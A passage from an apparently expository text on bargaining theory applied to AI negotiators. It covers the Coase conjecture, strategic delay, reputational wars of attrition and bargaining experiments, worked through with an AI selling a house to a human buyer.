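Extra rounds can still help the AI's side if it keeps the money when the talks fail. An AI seller has to keep the buyer interested enough to read its next offer, but an insurer's AI disputing a £300 claim gains if the claimant stops reading, because she gets nothing if she gives up. If each round costs her £3 worth of attention and costs the insurer a tenth of a penny, her costs reach £300 after 100 rounds and the insurer's after 300,000. *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) studies a similar game, in which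 each party pays to stay in and, if only one drops out, the other takes everything. When the costs are small and the parties are patient, every symmetric equilibrium of that game becomes a war of attrition.

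## Do frequent offers weaken a seller who does not know the buyer's valuation?

A seller that makes all the offers gets the whole surplus if it knows what the house is worth to the buyer. Suppose instead that the AI seller knows only that the buyer values the house at between £50,000 and £70,000, with every value equally likely. She knows that the AI will accept anything above £50,000. The AI still makes all the offers, and bargaining takes time but no effort.

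If the AI could make only one offer, it would again ask for £60,000, which half of all possible buyers would accept, giving it an expected gain of £5,000. But if it can make another offer after a refusal, it has an incentive to lower the price to £55,000. A buyer who values the house at £62,000 can foresee this. She would gain £2,000 by accepting now but £7,000 by waiting briefly, so she refuses. Many buyers who value the house at more than £60,000 therefore reject the AI's first offer.

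In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase conjectured that a seller of a durable good who can change its price quickly has almost no monopoly power. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe such a seller as competing with its own "future selves". Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, imagine a man who owns a mineral spring, pumps the water for free and can change his price at will. If he starts high and tries to charge each customer the most she would pay by quickly lowering the price, the customers know that the low prices are only moments away, so they wait for them.

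Gul and colleagues also show that a seller facing many buyers with different valuations has the same problem as a seller facing one buyer whose valuation it doesn't know, provided nobody reacts to what a single buyer does. The conjecture therefore applies both to an AI selling one house and to an AI selling a program to thousands of people.

### The opening price

To calculate the price, we can measure valuations and prices as amounts above £50,000, in units of £20,000, so that the AI's cost is 0 and the buyer's valuation v is uniform on 0 to 1. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) solve this example for a common discount factor δ in their survey, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*.

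Since a buyer with more to gain loses more by waiting, a price that attracts one buyer also attracts everyone with a higher valuation. After any number of refusals, the remaining valuations therefore run from 0 to some number u. The AI then faces the original problem on a smaller scale. So let us look for an equilibrium in which it always asks for γu and the remaining buyers are worth πu² to it. (The square appears because both the price and the chance that the buyer is still there shrink with u.)

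Suppose a price p attracts buyers with valuations down to w. The buyer at w must be indifferent between paying p now and paying γw one interval later:

w − p = δ(w − γw), so p = a · w, where a = 1 − δ + δγ.

The AI chooses w to maximise

a w (u − w) + δ π w².

The first term is the price times the chance of selling now, and the second is the discounted profit from the buyers who remain. At the best w, the derivative is zero:

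a(u − 2w) + 2δπw = 0.

If we multiply this condition by w/2 and subtract it from the profit, we are left with a w u/2, which is half the price times u. So π = γ/2, and the AI's expected profit at the start is half its opening price.

Since the price a w equals γu, we can replace w by γu/a in the condition. It becomes a² − 2γa + δγ² = 0, or

(a − γ)² = (1 − δ)γ².

Write z for √(1 − δ). Because some buyers accept each offer, a is larger than γ, so a = γ(1 + z). By definition, a is also z² + (1 − z²)γ. Setting the two equal gives

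γ = z / (1 + z).

This is the opening price. It also follows that a = z, so a buyer accepts any price up to z times her valuation. For the house, with both sides discounting at 10% a year:

| δ | Time between offers | Opening price on the 0–1 scale | House price | AI's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No second offer | 0.50 | £60,000 | £5,000 |
| 0.9 | About a year | 0.24 | £54,805 | £2,403 |
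| 0.99 | About five weeks | 0.09 | £51,818 | £909 |
| 0.9999 | About nine hours | 0.01 | £50,198 | £99 |
| 0.999999997 | One second | 0.00006 | £50,001 | 56p |

Ausubel and colleagues give 4.2% of the highest valuation for weekly offers and 1.63% for daily ones, equivalent to house prices of about £50,840 and £50,326. The AI's margin over £50,000 halves every six weeks with daily offers, every nine days with hourly offers, and in under three and a half hours with an offer every second. A faster AI reaches the low prices sooner, so even a buyer who values the house at £70,000 won't pay much to avoid the wait.

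Suppose the human opens her messages only at nine each morning. The AI can change its price 86,400 times in between, but she can accept only the price it is asking at nine. The effective interval between offers is therefore a day, so the AI opens at £50,326 and can expect £163 instead of 56p. Her slow reading helped her when the AI knew her valuation, because it made the AI's refusals more costly, but here it hurts her by restoring some of the AI's ability to stick to a price. If she let the AI know that she would look every hour, its opening price would fall to £50,067.

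### How far ahead must they look?

The calculation assumes that the AI can go on making offers forever. If both sides know when its last offer will come, it will ask for half the highest remaining valuation at that point, since nothing can follow. Let γ_n be the opening price on the 0–1 scale when n offers remain. The same steps as before give

γ_n = a² / (a + 1 − δ), where a = 1 − δ + δγ_(n−1),

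which we can rewrite as

γ_n = δγ_(n−1) + (1 − δ)² / (a + 1 − δ).

When offers are frequent, the second term is tiny at first, and each additional offer multiplies the price by δ. If the last offer is a time T away, the opening price is therefore close to ½ · e^(−rT), however many offers fit into T. At 10% a year, the house price is about £59,900 if the last offer is a month away and £59,050 if it is a year away. The AI's margin halves if the last offer is about seven years away.

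This qualification is serious because the low prices in the table depend on the buyer expecting the AI to still be cutting its price years from now if nobody buys. That is plausible for a program that a company will sell indefinitely, but less so for a house whose owner is moving in September. The higher the discount rate, the shorter the relevant future. At 10% a week, seven weeks of further offers halve the margin.

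### When every buyer would pay well above the seller's cost

In the example, some buyers value the house at barely more than £50,000. Suppose instead that the AI knows there is a 90% chance that the buyer values it at £70,000 and a 10% chance that the buyer values it at £58,000. If the AI could make only one offer, it would ask for £70,000 and expect a gain of £18,000. With daily offers and a discount rate of 10% a year, it first asks for £58,013.

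The AI never asks for less than £58,000, because every buyer would accept £58,000. It is willing to ask for that price once the chance that the buyer values the house at £70,000 has fallen to 40%. At that point, a sure £8,000 is worth as much to it as a 40% chance of £20,000. In equilibrium, a buyer with the high valuation accepts early prices often enough that the AI gets to £58,000 by its fifth offer at the latest, however quickly the offers come. With daily offers she would wait at most four days for that price, and avoiding that wait is worth only £13 to her.

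Gul and colleagues prove that when the lowest valuation exceeds the seller's cost, the equilibrium is unique except in rare cases, and bargaining ends after a finite number of offers. As offers become more frequent, the price approaches the lowest valuation. The AI's extra speed therefore pushes its price down towards £58,000, which is still £8,000 above its cost.

### A reputation for cutting the price slowly

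When the lowest valuation doesn't exceed the seller's cost, as in the first example, Gul and colleagues must also assume that buyers follow stationary strategies, meaning that each buyer accepts or rejects the current price without regard to earlier prices. With this assumption, the opening price still falls to the seller's cost as offers become frequent.

Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, drop the assumption and prove that frequent offers then allow any expected profit from zero up to what the seller could earn from a single offer, which is £5,000 in the house example.

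Suppose the AI opens at £60,000 and then lowers its margin over £50,000 by only 1% a year. If it cuts the price faster, buyers conclude that it will behave as in the table from then on, and they wait for a price close to £50,000. While it keeps to the schedule, a buyer who values the house at £61,000 has no reason to wait. A year's delay would lower the price by about £100, but it would also reduce the value of her £1,000 gain by a tenth, or about £100. Everyone with a higher valuation buys at once. The AI can expect about £4,960 in total.

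The AI must still want to keep to its price schedule after the buyer refuses an offer. With daily offers, keeping to the schedule is worth about £830, while abandoning it is worth about £90. With hourly offers, abandoning it is worth only £19. If the AI could change its price only once a year, abandoning the schedule would be worth some £1,300, and its reputation would collapse. Faster offers therefore help the AI, because it would lose more money if its reputation collapsed.

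Ausubel and colleagues argue that economists shouldn't exclude such equilibria by assumption. They compare doing so to studying a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which neither player may respond to the other's past moves. This is a good argument against treating the Coase conjecture as a law, but it leaves the theory unable to predict anything narrower than a range from zero to £5,000. The reputation also requires that some buyer might value the house at almost exactly £50,000. If every buyer valued it at £50,001 or more, bargaining would have a last offer, and working backwards from it would leave only the low-price equilibrium. Real buyers and sellers probably wouldn't bargain differently because of that £1.

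### Why the buyer says nothing

Ausubel and Deneckere (1992), in *Bargaining and the Right to Remain Silent*, study a buyer and seller who take turns making offers when only the buyer knows her valuation. They find that when turns are short enough, the buyer only offers prices that the seller is certain to refuse.

Suppose turns come a day apart, both sides discount at 10% a year, and only buyers who would gain more than £12,000 at a price of £50,000 make serious offers. A buyer just above that cutoff who made a serious offer would reveal that the house is worth at least £62,000 to her. The AI could then bargain as in Rubinstein's game and get about £56,000. If she made no serious offer, the AI would believe that her valuation was below £62,000, and its next price would be about £50,274, so she does better to wait. The same comparison applies whatever the cutoff, so no buyer makes a serious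 offer.

In the uniform example, the buyer stays silent whenever δ exceeds 0.839. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that allows turns up to 21 months apart, so her silence doesn't require an especially fast AI. The result assumes stationary strategies and some technical restrictions, including that the AI draws the same conclusion from any two offers it is certain to refuse.

The buyer's turns take time even when she makes no offer, so the AI can make a serious offer only every other day. It therefore opens at about £50,457, instead of the £50,326 it would ask if it made an offer every day. A buyer who never uses her right to make offers pays £131 more than she would without that right.

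That right is worth far more to her when the lowest possible valuation is £58,000. Ausubel and colleagues describe an equilibrium for two possible valuations in which both kinds of buyer make unacceptable offers until the AI is convinced that the valuation is low. The buyer then proposes what she would propose in Rubinstein's game if the AI knew that her valuation was £58,000, and the AI accepts. With frequent offers, the price is close to £54,000. If the AI had made all the offers, the price would have been close to £58,000.

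The buyer's right to make offers also limits what a reputation can achieve. With frequent alternating offers, the AI can't get more than half the surplus from the buyer with the highest valuation, because she could get the other half even if the AI knew her valuation. If the AI makes nine offers for each of hers, she is guaranteed only a tenth of the surplus.

### Waiting as evidence

In these games the buyer can't choose how long to wait before her next turn. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) let each party choose the time between offers, subject to a minimum. A party can then wait much longer than the minimum to show that it has little to gain.

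In the earlier example, the buyer values the house at either £70,000 or £58,000. If the minimum time is close to zero and the AI thinks the higher valuation is likely enough, it opens at £60,000. A buyer with the high valuation accepts this price, which splits the surplus equally. A buyer with the low valuation refuses, waits for a time T, and then offers £54,000, which splits her smaller surplus equally. The AI accepts because it now believes that her valuation is low.

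The wait has to be long enough that the high-valuation buyer wouldn't imitate her. Accepting £60,000 gives that buyer £10,000, and imitation would give her £16,000 after a delay of T, so

£10,000 = e^(−rT) · £16,000.

The delay T is therefore ln(1.6)/r, which is 4.7 weeks at a discount rate of 10% a week, or 4.7 years at 10% a year. It doesn't depend on the minimum time between offers. At the weekly rate, even a buyer who could answer in a second has to wait 4.7 weeks, because a buyer with a higher valuation would gain by imitating a shorter silence.

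The AI benefits from this. If nine buyers in ten have the high valuation, it can expect £9,250, compared with little more than £4,000 when the two sides exchange offers quickly and at fixed intervals. The low-valuation buyer pays the same £54,000 in both games, but has to wait weeks for that price.

Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extends the idea to a whole range of valuations. Suppose again that the buyer's valuation is uniform between £50,000 and £70,000, and measure it on the 0–1 scale. Buyers with valuations above some w accept the opening offer at once. If one of the others waits for a time t, the AI infers a valuation b(t) and settles for half of it. Her payoff from waiting is

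e^(−rt) · (v − b(t)/2).

She must do best by waiting exactly as long as her true valuation requires. This condition gives b′(t) = −r b(t), so b(t) = w · e^(−rt). The AI opens at w/2, and its expected profit is

(1 − w) · w/2 + w²/6.

The first term comes from buyers who accept at once, and the second is the discounted profit from those who wait. The sum is largest at w = 3/4, which gives these outcomes at a discount rate of 10% a week:

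| Buyer's valuation | Wait before her offer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| £65,000 or more | None, she accepts | £57,500 |
| £64,000 | 5 days | £57,000 |
| £60,000 | 4 weeks | £55,000 |
| £55,000 | 11 weeks | £52,500 |
| £51,000 | 27 weeks | £50,500 |

The AI can expect £3,750, about three quarters of what it could earn by committing to a single offer.

The buyer's delay can reveal her valuation only if nobody can interrupt it. Once she has chosen to wait 4.7 weeks, the AI knows that her valuation is £58,000, and both would rather settle at £54,000 immediately. But if the AI could make her that offer during the delay, a high-valuation buyer would also delay to get it. Admati and Perry therefore assume that a party that chooses a delay can't receive anything until it ends. Cramton instead assumes that nobody may revise an offer before the other side has countered it, and suggests that a party might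 hold back because an unprompted discount would look weak. He concedes that such reputations can support a large set of other equilibria.

Fast communication makes both assumptions harder to believe. An AI seller can send a better price at any time during the 4.7 weeks, and the buyer will probably see it on her phone. On the other hand, if the buyer uses an AI that normally answers within a second, a silence of several weeks is clearly deliberate. A human who takes five days to reply may be trying to show that she doesn't need the house, or she may have been busy.

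### When neither side knows the other's valuation

The AI's owner may also have a private valuation. In Cramton's model, both sides start silent, and each grows more pessimistic about the gains from trade the longer the other makes no offer. Eventually the party with more to gain makes an offer, and the timing reveals its valuation. The other party either accepts or waits before making a counteroffer. If there are gains from trade, they agree after at most two offers.

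With uniform valuations and a discount rate of 10% a year, the parties' payoffs differ by less than 0.1% whether they can make offers every day, every hour or every minute. In the example with stationary strategies, the AI's expected profit would fall from £163 with daily offers to £34 with hourly offers and about £4 with offers every minute. Cramton stresses that his equilibrium is only one of a continuum.

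If only the seller makes offers, frequent offers can prevent a deal. Ausubel and colleagues describe equilibria in which the seller's offers reveal its cost, and buyers then respond with stationary strategies. When offers are frequent, a seller that revealed the lowest possible cost would earn almost nothing, so it would rather pretend to have a higher cost. In these equilibria, sellers with higher costs wait an extremely long time to trade, which deters low-cost sellers from imitating them. When the two sides' possible valuations overlap completely, the probability of trade falls to zero as the time between offers shrinks.

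This is an extreme case, and it again depends on stationary strategies. No bargaining procedure can realise every possible gain from trade when both valuations are private and the parties can't be sure that trade would bring any gain. But in the uniform example, the best procedure realises 84% of the gains, and Ausubel and colleagues report that equilibria with frequent seller offers can come arbitrarily close to that share.

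### What would a fast seller have to promise?

Making offers quickly can hurt an AI seller that doesn't know the buyer's valuation when the buyer expects it to keep cutting the price and loses little by waiting. To avoid this, the AI has to convince her that no better offer will follow soon, and just announcing that £60,000 is its final price won't do that.

In the uniform example with a discount rate of 10% a year, a credible promise to wait a week after each refusal would raise the AI's expected profit from 56p to £420. A promise to wait a year would raise it to £2,358. But after a refusal at £60,000, both the AI and a buyer who values the house at £58,000 would want to break the promise. For the promise to be credible, the buyer has to know that the AI can't break it, so some other person or system must control when the AI can send a new price. A fixed date after which the owner will withdraw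 the house would raise the expected profit even more, provided the buyer believes that he won't extend it.

Even if the promise is genuine, buyers must believe it. KyungMin Kim studies buyers who are unsure whether a seller can change its price. A committed seller that chooses its price rationally still charges the competitive price unless buyers think commitment is likely enough. If buyers doubted that an owner had locked his AI's price, he would therefore still have to sell near £50,000.

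Being able to leave may not help the seller either. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who can end the talks and sell on an open market. This option can stop a buyer with a low valuation from revealing it through a long silence. High-valuation buyers then no longer always accept the opening offer at once, and the seller ends up with less.

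A slow seller can convince buyers more easily. If the owner handled the sale himself and everyone knew he could revise his price only once a month, he could open at about £51,670 and expect £835, about five times what an AI making daily offers could expect.

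## Does offer frequency matter when either side may be unwilling to give way?

An AI seller that thinks the buyer may value the house at only £60,000 has to be ready to sell at £60,000. It has the same problem if it knows she values the house at £70,000 but suspects she is too stubborn to pay more than £60,000, because both kinds of buyer refuse the same offers. The AI can imitate stubbornness too, though it can't imitate a buyer's low valuation.

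In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model bargaining in which each party may, with a small probability, be a stubborn type that always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A flexible party can pass for a stubborn one by making the same demand and sticking to it. Bargaining then becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

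### Who gives in first?

Suppose the AI demands a share α_A of the surplus and the buyer demands α_H, and the two add up to more than 1. A buyer who gives in gets 1 − α_A. If the AI gives in first, she gets α_H, which is α_A + α_H − 1 more. While she waits, she loses interest on the 1 − α_A she could have now. If the AI gives in at a rate κ_A, she is indifferent between waiting and giving in when

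r_H (1 − α_A) = κ_A (α_A + α_H − 1).

Solving this for κ_A, and the AI's matching condition for κ_H, gives

κ_A = r_H (1 − α_A) / (α_A + α_H − 1)

κ_H = r_A (1 − α_H) / (α_A + α_H − 1).

After the first moment, a flexible party can't give in at a predictable time. If the AI were likely to give in on Friday, the buyer wouldn't give in on Thursday, and the AI would then have no reason to wait until Friday. So each gives in at a random time, at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between giving in and waiting. Neither rate depends on how quickly or how often either party makes offers.

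Suppose the AI demands 0.9, a price of £68,000, and the buyer demands 0.5, a price of £60,000. Both discount at 10% a week, and each is stubborn with a probability of 1%. Then the AI gives in at a rate κ_A of 2.5% a week, and the buyer at a rate κ_H of 12.5%. While they wait, the buyer forgoes interest on the £2,000 she would gain by accepting the AI's price, and the AI forgoes interest on the £10,000 it would gain by accepting hers. She therefore has to give in at five times the AI's rate for the AI to be willing to wait.

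Since only flexible parties give in, each week without a concession makes it more likely that a party is stubborn. This probability grows at the party's rate κ, so it would rise from 1% to certainty in 37 weeks for the buyer and 184 weeks for the AI. But in equilibrium both must reach certainty at the same time. If the buyer were certain to be stubborn first, a flexible AI would give in at that moment. A flexible buyer would expect this and stop giving in shortly before, which contradicts the assumption that she gives in at a constant rate.

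The AI therefore has to catch up at the start. To reach certainty in 37 weeks, it has to begin at 0.01^0.2, or about 40%. It can get there only by giving in immediately so often that holding out becomes strong evidence of stubbornness. The probability that it gives in at the outset is

1 − 0.01 / 0.01^0.2 = 1 − 0.01^0.8, or about 97.5%.

A flexible AI can expect £10,000, no more than if it had asked for £60,000. A flexible buyer can expect £9,799. With equal discount rates and equal chances of being stubborn, the party that demands less always wins this race. The AI could win with a demand of 0.9 only if the buyer initially believed there was more than a 40% chance that the AI was stubborn.

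This gives both sides a reason to moderate their demands. Abreu and Gul prove that if stubborn types are rare on both sides and make a wide enough range of demands, the AI gets a share close to r_H / (r_A + r_H). Rubinstein's game gives the same share in the limit of frequent offers when both sides reply equally fast. A buyer who takes an hour to reply to an AI that takes a second can then expect about £10,000 instead of £5.55.

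In this limit they also agree almost immediately. If demands can't adjust, much of the surplus can be lost. When both sides demand three quarters of it and are equally patient and equally likely to be stubborn, neither gives in at the outset. Each flexible party expects only £5,000. Together, that is half the surplus, and delay destroys the rest. Pei and Vairo (2023) show in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* that delay can also persist when the seller's cost is private, because a seller whose cost is above the buyer's offer can credibly refuse it forever.

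The theory describes some real disputes better than others. Wolitzky's *Lecture 12* (2024) reports that field studies of union contracts found more compromises than war-of-attrition models predict, and that one side rarely gave in completely.

### Why extra offers don't help

The calculation above leaves out offers, so it can't by itself prove that their frequency doesn't matter. Abreu and Gul's main theorem addresses this. It covers almost any procedure, including offers that alternate, offers that cross, and a thousand offers by the AI for each one by the buyer, as long as each side has at least one chance to make an offer in every short interval. As that interval shrinks, the bargaining after the opening demands approaches the war of attrition, whatever the order or relative frequency of the offers.

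A party that changes its demand reveals that it is flexible. If the other side may still be stubborn, revealing this is nearly as bad as giving in. Abreu and Gul credit the basic argument to the economist Roger Myerson, who recast the Coase conjecture in terms of reputation.

The house example can show how strong this effect is. Let the AI make all the offers, at intervals τ, while the buyer can only accept or refuse. If both were known to be flexible, the AI would get £70,000. Now suppose the AI is known to be flexible, but with probability s the buyer is a stubborn type that insists on a share α. If the AI gives in now, it gets 1 − α. It could instead offer her δα now and give in one interval later if she refuses. A flexible buyer would accept δα, so this plan is worth

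(1 − s)(1 − δα) + s · δ(1 − α) = (1 − α) + (1 − δ)(α − s).

The AI therefore gives in once s reaches α. To find out when it makes its earlier offers, let m be the number of flexible buyers for each stubborn one, so that s = 1/(1 + m). Let m_k be the value of m at which the AI is indifferent between having k and k − 1 more offers to make before it gives in. Then m_0 = 0, m_1 = (1 − α)/α, and the same comparison one offer earlier each time gives

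m_(k+1) − m_k = (m_k − m_(k−1)) / (α δ^k).

When offers are frequent, δ is close to 1 and the thresholds for s are α, α², α³ and so on. If a stubborn buyer insists on half the surplus and s starts at 1%, the AI gives in by its seventh offer at the latest, because seven halvings take 100% below 1%. As in the example with two possible valuations, the AI can charge a flexible buyer only what she would pay to avoid waiting for that offer. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this gives:

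| Time between the AI's offers | Longest the AI holds out | Opening price |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 6 seconds | £60,000 |
| One day | 6 days | £60,016 |
| One month | 6 months | £60,488 |
| One year | 5 years | £63,935 |

With daily offers, a 1% chance that the buyer is stubborn costs the AI almost £10,000. A one-in-a-million chance would cost nearly as much, since the AI would open at £60,052.

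We should be suspicious that such a small doubt has such a large effect, just as we were when 23 pence of interest decided who got £20,000. Abreu and Gul concede that both theories are open to this objection, but reply that a small doubt can grow during the talks, because each refusal makes it more likely that the other side is stubborn, whereas the cost of waiting an hour stays small. This is a reasonable defence, though the AI must also have some idea of what a stubborn buyer would demand.

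Wolitzky (2012), in *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality"*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model where each party knows little more than that the other is rational. Any procedure with frequent enough offers gives the same result, unless offers come in separate rounds and the parties also reason at length about each other's reasoning, which is enough to solve Rubinstein's game.

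### What if the buyer can speak only once a day?

The theorem requires both sides to have frequent chances to make offers, a condition that a slow human may not meet. Abreu and Gul use it to ensure that a party known to be flexible, which in the table is the AI, can give in shortly before any delay would end. The buyer in the table makes no offers and still gets nearly half the surplus when the AI makes daily offers. The requirement is therefore stricter than necessary in this case, since she only needs regular chances to accept or refuse.

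Her slowness matters more if she is the one known to be flexible. Suppose she makes one offer a day, the AI can only accept or reject it, and there is a 1% chance that the AI is stubborn and insists on £18,000 of the surplus. Under the same equations with the roles exchanged, she opens by offering the AI about £17,800 if both discount at 10% a year. If both discount at 10% a week, she offers only about £13,100, because she can hold out for up to 22 days and the AI would lose a lot by waiting that long.

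One offer a day is therefore frequent enough when a day's delay costs little, as in most house sales, but it may not be when a day's delay costs a lot. Abreu and Gul also let offers become frequent before they let stubbornness become rare. If both sides are certain that the other is flexible, the earlier formulas apply again, and the AI again benefits from making offers faster.

Speed might still help the AI make its demand first, which can affect the outcome when several demands are possible. Abreu and Gul distinguish going first from a trivial change in timing, such as pausing for ten seconds instead of five. But the order of the opening demands also stops mattering in the limit where stubborn types are rare.

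### Can software prove that it is stubborn?

A variant by the economist Shinsuke Kambe suits an AI whose owner may lock its price and become unreachable. In it, as Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain, both parties start out flexible, but each may become stuck with its opening demand, with probability z_A for the AI and z_H for the buyer. They choose demands that add up to exactly 1 and would tie in the race to certainty. Solving those two conditions gives the AI a share of

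r_H ln z_H / (r_A ln z_A + r_H ln z_H).

With equal discount rates and a 1% chance that the buyer gets stuck, the prices are:

| Chance that the AI gets stuck | Price |
|---|---|
| One in a million | £55,000 |
| 0.01% | £56,667 |
| 1% | £60,000 |
| 10% | £63,333 |
| 50% | £67,384 |
| 90% | £69,553 |

The AI's share falls slowly as the buyer becomes more certain that it will give way, but it loses everything once she is completely certain. Abreu and Gul prove the corresponding result for their own model. If the chance that one party is stubborn falls to zero, the other party gets the largest share that any stubborn type on its side demands. People can rarely be certain that another person will back down. But if a buyer knows that the owner can change the AI's minimum price at any moment, and would do so to save the sale, the AI may have no reputation for stubbornness.

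Proof that the AI won't give way would be very valuable. A flexible buyer would pay £68,000 if she could verify that the AI would never accept less and that the owner couldn't replace it.

For reply times not to matter, a stubborn AI must refuse anything below its fixed demand. Abreu and Gul credit a referee with a counterexample in which a stubborn type asks for one share but would accept 80% of it. Suppose a stubborn AI asks for 0.9 and has a hidden minimum of 0.72. The buyer offers 0.72, which reveals that she is flexible. A flexible AI that replies fast enough to get 0.85 in Rubinstein's game refuses the offer. This reveals that it is flexible too, since a stubborn AI would have accepted, and it gets 0.85. Reply times therefore matter when the AI may have a hidden minimum, as sellers' software may well have.

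The opportunity to prove a claim can weaken a party's bargaining position. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2023) models a negotiation in which one party occasionally gets the chance to issue an ultimatum, which forces the other to either give in or let an outsider, such as a court, judge the claim. A party with a justified claim always uses this chance. One with an unjustified claim may bluff, but if it does so too rarely, the other party will treat its silence as evidence that the claim is unjustified.

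When justified claims are rare and can take many values, the frequency of these chances replaces the party's discount rate in the formula for its share if the frequency is higher than that rate. If both sides discount at 10% a year and the AI has one such chance a year on average, the price falls from £60,000 to £51,818. With one a month, it falls to £50,165. An AI that could call in an auditor at any time would therefore do badly if it hardly ever called one in. When justified claims are more common, Ekmekci and Zhang find that the opportunity can also help a party whose claim has an intermediate probability of being justified.

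An AI also has more to lose by giving in if it bargains with several people under the same settings. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies one party that bargains with two others at once and is either stubborn with both or flexible with both. Everyone sees who gives in, so if that party gives in to one opponent, it must immediately give in to the other.

Suppose an AI is selling two houses, each with a surplus of £20,000. Everyone is equally patient and demands three quarters of the surplus. The first buyer has a 4% chance of being stubborn, the AI 1.5% and the second buyer 1%. If the talks are separate and private, a flexible AI could expect £5,000 from the first buyer and £8,333 from the second, who is less likely than the AI to be stubborn.

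In public talks, the first buyer waits at the start, while the AI and the second buyer hold out against each other until both seem as likely to be stubborn as he is. Waiting for her now delays two sales, and the AI loses interest on the money from both, so she has to give in at twice the rate to keep it waiting. By the time the probability that she is stubborn has risen from 1% to 4%, the AI's has only doubled, so it needs to start at 2%. To rise from 1.5% to 2%, the AI must give in to both buyers at the outset with a probability of 25%. It can then expect only £10,000 in total, while the second buyer's expected gain rises from £5,000 to £7,500.

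Linking the talks doesn't change anyone's expected gain if the AI is at least as likely to be stubborn as either buyer. Otherwise, the AI never gains from the link and may lose. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser find that the AI may have to give in early even if buyers see only that a sale took place, not who gave in.

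## What do people do in bargaining experiments?

Several of the results so far require a person to accept almost nothing because refusing would bring even less. In 1982, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In theory the proposer keeps nearly everything, but Zwick and Mak report in their review, *Gaming with Fairness*, that proposers offered far more than the smallest possible amount and responders often refused positive offers of less than half.

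Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, accept that half is the most common offer, even with large stakes and repeated play against new opponents, but argue that this doesn't refute the idea that experienced people maximise money. Any split is a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game, and moving from one equilibrium to another can take a very long time. In one simulation, proposers dividing $40 began by keeping about $7, barely moved for some 5,000 rounds, and ended up keeping $30. Laboratory experiments usually allow only about ten rounds, which may explain why experience changes behaviour so little in them. However, people who buy two or three houses in a lifetime also get too little practice for such a shift.

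### Does the more patient person get more?

Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal (1990) had pairs divide 60 Israeli shekels by alternating offers. Each refusal reduced the value of the money, at a rate set separately for each person. If the first mover kept 90% of the value after each refusal and the second mover 50%, Rubinstein's formula predicted that the first mover would get 91% of the sum. With the rates swapped it predicted 18%, and with both at 67% it predicted 60%. Zwick and Mak report that the average final offers were in the opposite order to these predictions.

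A rule that both people take home equal money fitted the results much better, and it can explain the reversal. Suppose the pair agree after one refusal, when a shekel is worth 0.9 to the patient person and 0.5 to the other. Under this rule, the patient person gets only 36% of the shekels.

A risk of breakdown had just as little effect. Kim and colleagues report that in an experiment by Zwick, Rapoport and Howard (1992), people's average opening demand was the same whether a refusal had a one in ten or a five in six chance of ending the talks. By the formula 1/(2 − p), where p is that chance, their demands should have risen from 53% to 86%.

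Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, gave people more opportunity to learn. One player had a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8, and a random draw chose the next proposer after each refusal. Theory predicted payoffs of 8 and 2 when the first player had the higher discount factor, and 4 each when the second did. Everyone played eight practice games against a computer that steered them towards one of these outcomes, then sixteen games against other people.

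People whose practice games had favoured the unequal outcome moved steadily towards 4 each when theory predicted it. When theory predicted 8 and 2, those who had practised the unequal outcome stayed at about 7 and 2.5, and those who had practised the equal outcome moved little or not at all towards the unequal one. Yet opening proposals favoured the proposer in all four treatments, so people did notice that proposing was an advantage.

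The experimenters first tried to explain the results by assuming that each person responds to recent agreements as if the next game will end in a similar agreement. This assumption predicted fairly well whether an opening proposal would be above or below the previous agreement, but they had to add a bias towards refusing unequal offers to get the size of the difference right. Binmore and Swierzbinski suggest that some people learn slowly or not at all, and estimate that roughly a tenth of the people in their bargaining experiments seem to ignore strategic considerations.

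### How many rounds ahead do people look?

An AI that countered in a second got nearly the whole surplus only if both parties reasoned back through tens of thousands of exchanges. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986) varied the number of rounds in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining* and found that most first players offered the same amount each time, which was what the money would be worth in the second round.

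Suppose $10 shrinks to $4 after one refusal and to $1.60 after two. With two rounds, the second player could demand almost all of the $4, so theory predicts an opening offer of $4. With three rounds, the second player would have to leave $1.60 for the first, so theory predicts an opening offer of only $2.40. The first players in the experiment would still have offered $4.

Their rule can't describe fast bargaining, because a seller who followed it would offer the buyer everything except the 23 pence that an hour's delay costs. But it suggests that people look about one round ahead. If the AI and the buyer look one hourly exchange ahead and then expect an equal split, the AI's speed is worth about 11 pence.

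### When each refusal costs a fixed amount

In a second experiment from 1990, Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal replaced shrinking money with a fixed charge per round. Pairs divided 30 shekels, and each round cost one person 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. In theory, the person with the lower cost gets nearly everything, and Zwick and Mak report that this generally happened once people had experience. Kim and colleagues describe the same experiment less favourably and mention no significant cost advantage, but they discuss it together with the experiment on shrinking money. Zwick and Weg later replicated the extreme splits.

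Zwick and Mak suggest why people resist one kind of advantage and give in to the other. When the money shrinks, the weaker person can keep refusing until both shares are close to zero and therefore nearly equal. With fixed costs, each refusal costs the weaker person more than the stronger one, so refusing increases the inequality.

If this is right, people should resist more when they can leave. Weg and Zwick (1994) tested this by having pairs bargain over $20, with one player paying $2.00 per round and the other $0.10. By the third game that a low-cost player opened, that player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games when neither side could quit, and in none when either side could. In theory the right to quit changes nothing, since a person who quits gets nothing, and high-cost players used it in only 4 of 108 games. A house buyer can always quit, so the games without that right are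 a poor guide to what an AI seller would get.

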